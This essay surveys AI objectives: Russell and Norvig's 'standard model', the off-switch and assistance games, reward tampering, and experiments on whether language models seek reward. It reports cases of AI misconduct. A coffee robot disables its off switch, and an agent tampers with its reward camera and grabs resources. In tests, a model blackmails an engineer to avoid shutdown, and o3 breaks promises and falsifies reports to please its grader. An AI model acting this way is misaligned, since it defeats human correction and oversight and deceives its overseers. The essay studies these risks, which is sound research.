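Somebody has to supply an agent's goals, whatever form they take. In earlier editions of their textbook, Russell and Norvig mostly assumed that somebody could. In the fourth, they call this assumption the standard model and point out that several other fields share it. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards, and economists maximise a person's utility or a society's welfare. Russell and Norvig write that the standard model is probably the wrong one in the long run, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. This criticism is unusual for a textbook, since most of the later chapters teach methods that follow the model.

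Russell told ERR in November 2026 that he had missed the problem when writing the first edition. In the research of the time, each task seemed to come with its own measure of success. A route finder should find the shortest path, a game player should win, and a robot should pick up the cup or fry the egg. In the real world, he said, no single measure can include everything that matters. He added that the first edition already contained examples of the problem, such as its robot vacuum cleaner.

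### What the measure leaves out

If the designer scores the vacuum robot on the dirt it picks up, the robot can raise its score by dumping dirt and cleaning it again. If the floor has five units of dirt and each unit picked up scores one point, a robot that cleans up and stops gets 5 points, while one that dumps and re-cleans a unit every two steps gets about 500 in 1,000 steps. The second robot's reasoning is sound, and it is the more rational of the two by the designer's own measure.

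Russell and Norvig suggest awarding a point for each clean square at each time step, which removes the robot's reason for dumping dirt. But this measure leaves out noise, so the robot has no reason to avoid running at three in the morning. It also leaves out the family's convenience. Because people bring in dirt, a sufficiently capable robot would score higher by keeping them out of the room. The designer can add noise and convenience to the measure, but the list of things to add has no obvious end.

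The fourth edition's main example is a self-driving car. If its only goal is safety, it should stay in the garage, so the designer has to weigh safety against getting somewhere. Say that a completed trip is worth 1 and the chance of a serious crash is one in 100,000. If a crash counts as −10,000, the trip is worth 0.9 on average and the car sets off. If a crash counts as −1,000,000, the trip is worth −9 on average and the car never leaves. The designer must also decide how much the car may annoy other drivers or shake its passengers. Leaving comfort out gives it a weight of zero, so the car will brake violently throughout the trip to arrive a second earlier.

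The problem gets worse as machines improve, because a stronger optimiser finds more such trades. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives the example of social media programs that choose what to show people, usually with the objective of getting clicks. He argues that these programs learn what users like, but also learn to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

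A fixed objective can also give a machine a reason to resist correction. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 8, and disabling it has an expected value of 10. So the robot prefers to disable the switch, even if it has no survival instinct.

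Defenders of the standard model can reply that designers revise their measures all the time, as when someone notices the dirt on the floor and changes the vacuum cleaner's program. That works for vacuum cleaners, and for chess or route finding, where the task comes with its objective, but it is a poor answer for a machine that can prevent the revision or do permanent damage before anyone notices.

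### Interfering with the reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a badly chosen measure from manipulating the measuring process itself, which researchers call wireheading. A better measure would fix the first problem, which the robot that dumps dirt illustrates, but not the second. To prevent wireheading, the designer needs an agent that does not or cannot control its own reward.

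Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced reward maximiser would tamper with its reward. Their thought experiment, which Cohen describes in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, assumes that we already have a correct measure of how good the world is. A magic box displays this measure as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn what its rewards depend on.

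Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. Its reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number that the camera sees. The agent can find out by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows a steady 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. Without the test it expects a total of 600. If the test fails and the agent loses one step's reward, it still gets 599.4, and if the test succeeds it gets 1,000. The expected total is

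0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 599.4 ≈ 603.4,

so the agent should try the card. The camera hypothesis is in fact true, because that is how the designers wired the system, and from then on the agent has no reason to care about the box.

An agent that secures its reward by putting a card in front of a camera has a reason to guard the card, because people might take it away. The agent can always make its reward a little more secure with more energy and better defences. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the researchers' conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

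The argument rests on six assumptions, and each of them gives critics or designers something to work on.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do. | A narrower program might never think of the camera. |
| It understands what learning is worth and acts accordingly. | An agent that cares only about the next reward would not bother: with one step left, the test is worth 0.01 and leaving things alone is worth 0.6. |
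| It has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis. | Training might produce an agent that wants what the reward stands for. |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little. | An agent that is very averse to risk might fear the test. |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that theory does not rule out. | Designers can restrict its actions. |
| It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. | People might act early, while they can still win. |

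Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the assumption about possible actions fails for a simple system, but that internet access alone would give an advanced system many complex options. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted and risk-averse agents as remedies, but have concerns about both. For example, a short-sighted agent is of little use for a long project.

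Most of the dispute is about the bias towards the box. Critics object that an agent need not treat reward as its goal. Someone who plays a video game to win doesn't want a high score that comes from editing the score file, and would not conclude from the scoreboard that the file was the goal. Likewise, an agent with settled goals would use its abilities to pursue them, and would not keep using its reward to infer what they are.

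I think this objection limits the argument without refuting it.

It does not apply to an agent that by definition maximises the reward it receives. Wyeth and Hutter accept that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Training may not produce agents of this kind, but an agent that has picked up some other goal is not necessarily safer, because its designers may not know what that goal is.

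Other researchers have tried to design agents that have no incentive to tamper with their reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent treat reward as evidence about a utility function it is trying to learn. They then remove the incentive to tamper by constraining the agent's actions in a way defined by its own beliefs, without having to list forbidden actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that gathers rocks or diamonds and can rewrite its own reward function. The function currently rewards diamonds, but rocks are easier to find. If the agent judges plans by the function it will have later, it should rewrite the function to reward rocks. If it uses its present function instead, it has a reason not to make the change, because it would end up with fewer diamonds.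 This second design removes the reason to tamper, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop its designers from correcting a mistake in the function.

### Assistance games

Russell traces the trouble to a definition that researchers moved from people to machines. It makes sense to call people intelligent when their actions achieve their objectives, because people are entitled to objectives of their own. Machines are not, he argues, so they should pursue ours, and they will usually be uncertain what ours are. He proposes three principles:

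1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. In the simplest version, one person and one robot receive the same payoff. The person knows how the payoff depends on what happens, but the robot has only a probability distribution over the possibilities, which it updates as it watches the person. A robot that sees the person make coffee every morning should conclude that the person wants coffee, not that it should want coffee itself. The person knows that the robot is watching and may act differently to teach it.

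In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted uncertainty about the state of the world, and Russell finds it puzzling that they did not also accept uncertainty about the objective. One reason is that uncertainty about the objective often makes no difference to what an agent should do. If a robot thinks an action is worth anything from −40 to +60, with all values equally likely, and it can never learn more, it should act as if the value were 10. The uncertainty matters only when the robot can still get evidence about what people want.

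### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the smallest case in which it does matter. A robot considering an action can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

Russell's example, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells, is an assistant called Rob that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the booking's value to her is uniform between −40 and +60. There is a 0.6 chance that it is positive, with an average of 30, and a 0.4 chance that it is negative, with an average of −20. The three options are worth

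act at once: 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10
switch off: 0
let Alice decide: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Rob should ask. The gain of 8 comes entirely from the bookings Alice would turn down, much as the vacuum robot gained by looking for dirt before cleaning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

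The result holds only if the person's decision is related to what the action is worth. If Alice let a fraction *p* of proposals through at random, asking would be worth 10*p*, which is never more than the value of acting at once. A robot therefore has a reason to accept being switched off by a sensible person, but not by a random event such as lightning.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real people fall somewhere between perfect judgement and lightning. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula that covers any error rate. If Alice decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the value of the booking, asking her is worth

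0.6 × 30 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 18 − 26*e*.

This is more than 10 as long as she errs less than about 31% of the time, so Rob can tolerate fairly frequent mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a milder kind of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. Suppose Alice misjudges a booking worth 10 or −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth 40 or −40 only about 2%. On their model, she then gets about 14% of all decisions wrong, and asking her is still worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes regardless of the stakes, asking her would be worth about 14.4.

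There are also people a robot should not obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the child doesn't.

### When the robot becomes confident

The same reasoning applies to adults if the robot is sure enough of itself. If Rob instead believes that the booking's value is uniformly distributed between −10 and +90, acting at once is worth 40 and asking a perfect Alice is worth 40.5. The gain from asking is so small that Rob will book without asking if Alice errs more than about 1.2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain should defer only to someone who never errs, so it has the same problem as the robot with the coffee. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion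 in a model where the robot learns from a person's signals. In that model, if the person's rationality is limited, the robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

This is a problem because a good assistant learns. After ten years with Alice, Rob should know her taste in hotels very well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that programming a robot to stay uncertain anyway makes it less useful. If Rob ignores what it has learned about Alice, it will propose the wrong hotels. The loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more options.

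One can also argue that a confident robot is right not to ask, as with the toddler. Neth grants that Rob is acting rationally given its beliefs, but points out that this is reassuring only if its starting beliefs are reasonable. Suppose Alice can't afford the hotel, so the booking is really worth −30, but Rob's designers gave it a prior that runs from 5 to 15. Rob will treat any refusal as a mistake. If it thinks Alice makes mistakes at all, it will book the room.

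Neth's objection is strong because assistance games were supposed to spare designers from specifying the right objective, but designers must now specify the right prior over objectives instead. AIXI had a similar problem with its reference machine. A flawed prior is a less serious problem than a flawed objective because evidence can correct it, but only if the prior gives the true objective some probability and the robot keeps taking in evidence.

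An agent can listen to a person without letting her decide. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time in the second example, letting her decide is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Neth adds that some agents would not want to hear the answer at all, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case or doubt they will update their beliefs correctly. To show what is at stake, he describes a machine that is fairly sure we would accept a cure for climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and that goes ahead without asking.

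### Wrong models and private information

To learn preferences from behaviour, a robot needs a model of how the two are related. Most models assume that people choose what they prefer, apart from random slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors are systematic. People give too much weight to losses, for instance, and answer differently when a question is reworded. A robot whose model allows only for random slips may see a smoker repeatedly try and fail to quit, and conclude that the smoker likes cigarettes more than health. Learning the errors along with the preferences doesn't solve the problem by itself, because behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people consistently choose what they like least.

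A robot may also have a good model but know things that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues give an example in which an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to work only on 1.0 or only on 2.0. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on.

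| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code would give −1 on average, and a user with 2.0 should agree, since the average is 2, so the expected payoff is 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational. If it could tell the user everything it knew, it could always leave the decision to the user. But Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, prove that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best assistant defer less often. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because people most want an off switch for machines that know more than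 they do.

### Many people, one machine

The off-switch game includes only one person, so deferring to that person protects no one else. Suppose Alice's booking is worth 30 to her but takes the last rooms from two other travellers, who lose 20 each. She will approve it, although the three of them lose 10 in total.

Russell lists this among the open problems, together with cruel preferences, preferences for having more than one's neighbours, and preferences that change over time. If preferences can change, a machine could have a reason to make people easier to please. Russell is fairly optimistic about disagreement itself. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* he calls plural values "far from impossible to handle" and gives the example of a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports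 his view that a machine that lacks information should put humanity's interests above its user's.

Adding utilities requires a common scale, however, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the unit of each person's utility. Doubling Alice's numbers leaves her choices the same but raises the total for the booking from −10 to 20. Something other than preferences has to determine how one person's units compare with another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up the sum. They want the people affected to agree on norms for each role that a machine fills, such as tutor or assistant, and designers to build machines that follow those norms.

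### Is it still a rational agent?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their setting a "useful generalization" of the rational agent, which seems accurate. Rob still has beliefs, updates them and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The standard model is the special case in which the designers have stated the objective completely, so Rob has no uncertainty about it. Russell and Norvig accordingly widened their definition of AI in the fourth edition instead of replacing it.

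An assistance game changes how the performance measure relates to the utility function. The textbook had described the utility function as an internal copy of the performance measure. In an assistance game, the measure stays with the person, and the machine treats its own copy as an estimate. This repairs a real weakness in the standard model but keeps the rest of the framing, including the need for a prior, the heavy computation and the single scale of value. The proofs about deference assume that the machine maximises expected utility, so they offer little assurance about a machine that doesn't.

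### Prediction without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues made a more radical proposal to build a system, called Scientist AI, that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. One part would produce theories that could explain the data and give each a probability. The other would answer questions by averaging over the theories. This design keeps the weighted sum over programs in Hutter's equation and drops the search for the best action. Asked about the hotel, such a system would report a 0.4 chance that Alice will dislike it. It would not book the room or have any preference about whether someone else did.

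Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI for scientific research and as a check on systems that do act. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old records, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance of serious harm. If the company has set a limit of 1%, the software blocks the action. People still have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit, so part of the problem of specifying objectives remains. But listing harms to avoid is less demanding than describing everything people want.

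A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can use it to estimate the probability that each available action will achieve some goal, then take the action with the highest probability. Predictions can affect events even without such a program, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on it. If training rewards a system for forecasts that come true after people have read them, it may learn to favor self-fulfilling ones. Having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast avoids this, but such predictions are harder to check.

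The two proposals suit different jobs. Finding out whether a drug is safe doesn't require an agent, and a system with no goals has no reason to disable its off switch. A car that drives itself across town has to choose actions, so its designer still has to decide what it should do when it is uncertain what the passenger wants.

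## Do today's language models fit the rational-agent picture?

Nobody gave today's language models a utility function, so it takes experiments to find out whether they have goals. In the talk that Hindustan Times reported in November 2026, Russell called the systems built since the field turned to imitation in about 2020 "imitation humans". He thinks they have picked up human goals, because the people who wrote the training data want to stay alive, get rich, win votes and gain power. As evidence of a drive for self-preservation, he cited tests in which a model believed that an engineer might switch it off, searched the engineer's email, found evidence of wrongdoing and blackmailed him.

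Russell's description fits pretraining, which produces a predictor of human text. A predictor and a rational agent should use the same knowledge differently. Suppose 70% of club players in a chess position take a pawn and lose the game as a result. An accurate predictor gives that move a probability of 70%, while a rational player never makes it.

### Reward after imitation

But pretraining is only the first stage. Russell explained to ERR that developers next train the model to give helpful and polite answers, and then use reinforcement learning, with feedback from people or another AI, to teach it, for example, which questions to refuse. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. If the chess model earns a reward only for winning, this training makes the losing pawn grab less likely, however popular the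 move is with people.

The reinforcement learning stage of training has grown quickly. In February 2026 a manager at Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes how trainers build imitation websites, such as a bank's, where models try to work out how to complete a task.

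Models trained this way can keep working for a long time. Genewein and colleagues list several examples, including translating a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting patches for them. A system that does this has to notice its own mistakes and return to the task, which looks more like pursuing a goal than continuing a text. Russell's short history therefore leaves out the latest step, in which developers have gone back to rewarding success but now start with models trained to imitate text.

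### What companies mean by "agent"

The products that companies sell as "AI agents" are usually language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. Software passes the user's instruction to the model, runs each command the model writes, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again until the model's output indicates that the task is finished.

A chatbot without tools such as a browser is already an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense, because it receives messages and acts by writing replies. Its language model is also quite close to a literal policy, since it takes the history so far as input and returns a probability for each possible next token. When companies call a product an agent, they mean that it does more before a person checks on it, which is a difference of degree. They also use the word for products that make mistakes such as booking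 the wrong flight, so it doesn't imply rationality.

The textbook definition also requires a performance measure, and a language model has several candidates. Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight to Oslo. The user cares about the price and departure time, and the developer also wants the model to be honest about extra fees. The program that graded similar tasks in training may have checked only that a booking went through. As long as all three measures favor the same bookings, nobody can tell from the bookings which one the model is pursuing, if any.

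### Three descriptions of a trained model

On one view, the model remains a predictor that can play many characters, and later training mostly selects which one it plays. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motivations as features that the model uses to simulate a persona. These features sit between the model's input and the features that select each token. On this view, a model might blackmail an engineer because that is what a cornered character in a story would do.

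Another view is that reinforcement learning produces models that aim to maximise reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. A model that aimed to cure diseases, for example, would have to work out that scoring well in training might help it do so later, while a model that aimed for reward would already have a reason to score well.

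The model may also be a loose collection of habits that training reinforced because they tended to accompany success. Suppose half of a model's programs contain long comments, and 60% of those pass their tests, against 40% of the rest. If training reinforces the programs that pass, 60% of the reinforced programs will have long comments, and after a second round 69% will, even though comments aren't tested. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training (2026)* reproduces this effect in a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits positively correlated with quality became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

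These views predict different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose a model has learned to write code that passes tests, and then finds out that its grader, the program that scores its work, now rewards something else.

| Description | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A predictor playing a character | Whatever that character would do, so a conscientious programmer's work stays much the same |
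| A maximiser of reward | Switch to whatever the grader now rewards |
| A bundle of habits | Carry on as before, even if the habits no longer earn anything |

A program can act as if it had a goal without representing that goal, as the three-line vacuum program does with clean squares. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reward, which a model can earn consistently without having any internal concept of it. The paper cites a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent had learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, but this became clear only when someone moved the coin.

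Researchers therefore learn most by changing something after training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as one influence on the agents' behavior there. Such experiments can show which goal best describes an agent's behavior in a new environment, but an agent can carry a goal over without representing it.

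### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' stated preferences have the structure that decision theory requires. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. The 500 outcomes form nearly 125,000 pairs, so an algorithm picked the most informative ones.

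The answers varied from one attempt to the next, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

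The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. Circular preferences, which would expose an agent to a money pump, also became rarer with size, falling below 1% of sets of three outcomes in the largest models. Random answers would produce them in a quarter of sets. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, one comparison was between the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and the values they gave to individual candidates winning.

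This is good evidence that large models' stated preferences are more orderly than random answers or unrelated opinions would be. But part of the order comes from the method. Since models' answers can depend on which option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model chooses the parrot 90% of the time when the parrot comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the parrot gets the higher utility, even though the model usually rejects it when it comes second. Averaging is reasonable for finding an underlying tendency, but a model in use gets a question in one order and one wording, and the fitted utility is a weaker guide to what it will do then.

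The forced choice also makes completeness hard to test. Mazeika and colleagues take more decisive answers as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but a model with no preference between two outcomes still has to choose a letter. To tell indifference from a preferential gap, they would have to improve one outcome slightly and check whether the model then reliably chose it, as with the dollar added to the Fabergé egg.

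They also tested whether models follow these utilities when they answer freely. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility just over 60% of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but a model that names something else more than a third of the time maximises its utility only loosely. The test also measured what models said they would do rather than how they acted.

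The evidence so far concerns whether models answer as if they had a utility function. To find out whether a network also represents one, the researchers trained linear formulas to read an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In larger models, the formulas' estimates predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers. The information is therefore present in the network, but this doesn't show that the network uses it to choose.

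Some of the values the researchers found were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though its answers may show no such preference when it is asked directly. This ratio is less robust than it sounds, because the researchers assumed that utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. A constant difference of that amount between the utilities for two countries, which might come from how the model responds to their names, therefore produces an exchange rate of ten to one.

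The utilities of different companies' models also became more alike as the models grew more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' pretraining data overlaps, which would fit Russell's claim that models absorb their objectives from people. Coherent utilities also fit the character view, because a well-drawn character has consistent tastes, so we can't tell from coherence alone whether the utilities belong to the model or to a character it is playing.

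### Do models fail in a consistent direction?

A rational agent with the wrong goal should make mistakes that all point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of this formula for probabilities.)

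Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Long reasoning is often a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were clearly less consistent with one another than the shorter ones, though about as accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

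Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger transformers learned the location of the lowest point faster than they learned to follow a steady path to it. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

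That helps correct the assumption that any capable system consistently maximises an objective, but error-incoherence is the share of total error due to variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, while total error drops from 20 to 2. The second model is more reliable in practice. A system with inconsistent errors can still be pursuing a goal, just as a chess player whose rare blunders are all different can still be trying to win.

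The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective for such tasks was close to what the developers intended. They warn that when an objective is badly specified, the consistent error it causes could come to dominate as models get better at pursuing it. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the case that worries Russell most, a capable system pursuing the wrong objective. Random errors also tend to cancel out when answers are averaged. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. They point out that a system acting in the world often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo one and try again.

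Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with size is compatible with these results. They asked models for single-letter answers and averaged over many of them, while Hägele and colleagues looked at how much individual attempts at long tasks differ. A model can have a stable average ranking of outcomes and still be erratic in a two-hour programming job. Both groups used models that are now several generations old, so neither result shows how coherent the best current models are.

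### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models have something closer to a represented goal. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A rational agent should act differently when its beliefs about what will achieve its goal change, so they changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards and observed how the models acted.

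Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because capable models may recognise a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The researchers instead used further training to give the model false beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, in which the grader wants one thing and another authority wants the opposite. The documents never described how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to copy.
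2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each did what its grader was supposed to want.

The second authority was necessary. In early trials with only one, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style. Making the two authorities conflict rules out the possibility that the model follows one because it assumes the other agrees.

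In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
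|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded in each case, so the late version mostly followed the grader over its developers. Beliefs about the grader also affected the late version much more than the early one in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

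Broader tests used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, to find out whom the model would follow. Across four versions of o3 and 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew during training, while its preference among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. A better ability to absorb documents is therefore unlikely to explain the growth alone. The trend was clear on some evaluations and weak or uncertain on others.

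The method also passed a reasonable check on a model known to cheat, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained and that edited its tests. On short programming tasks, its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark and colleagues had less success with a model they had trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

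These experiments are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce something like the textbook's combination of belief and goal, because a model with only a fixed habit of finishing tasks would not respond to a document about graders. Evidence from inside models also supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal representations of environments that are easier and harder to cheat in, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This intervention shows that the network uses its representation of the grader, whereas reading utilities from a network does not show that the network uses them.

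Even so, a reward-seeking model need not work like AIXI. It may try to please the grader in coding tasks but pursue something else in conversation. It may also please the grader for the sake of another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself, and the test can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no effect when the method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may not be a reward seeker, but Højmark and colleagues caution that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. They had to adjust their own documents and training extensively to get reliable results.

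### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind can earn reward in at most 1,000 episodes, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all 10,000. If the same number of episodes covers 1,000 kinds of task, each trick can earn reward in at most ten episodes, but the general strategy can still earn it in all of them. The model can therefore come to use the general strategy more than the tricks, even if it rarely used that strategy at first.

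*Physics of RL* turns this argument into a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant. Plotting initial rarity against the variety required gives roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. For example, if making reward-seeking ten times rarer required five times as much variety, making it a hundred times rarer would require about 25 times as much.

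Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to make such arguments more rigorous. It introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers checked this framework on real models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

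Doing what the user wants is a general strategy, just as reward-seeking is. If the grader always rewarded exactly what the user wants, varied training would favour both equally. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something else, as when a model can pass a program's tests by editing them. Variety is therefore a good reason to expect general strategies to replace narrow habits, but a weaker reason to expect reward-seeking in particular.

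Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's usual reinforcement learning, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness in them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception and reward hacking.

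### Characters that change with the setting

Some results are hard to explain without the idea that a model takes on a character. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general. For instance, it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. In follow-up work, a model that had learned to call birds by their 19th-century names also began to express 19th-century opinions about women. This change makes sense if the model is a predictor, because the old names and the old opinions come from the same writers in its training data. It would not be expected from a reward maximiser or a bundle of separate habits.

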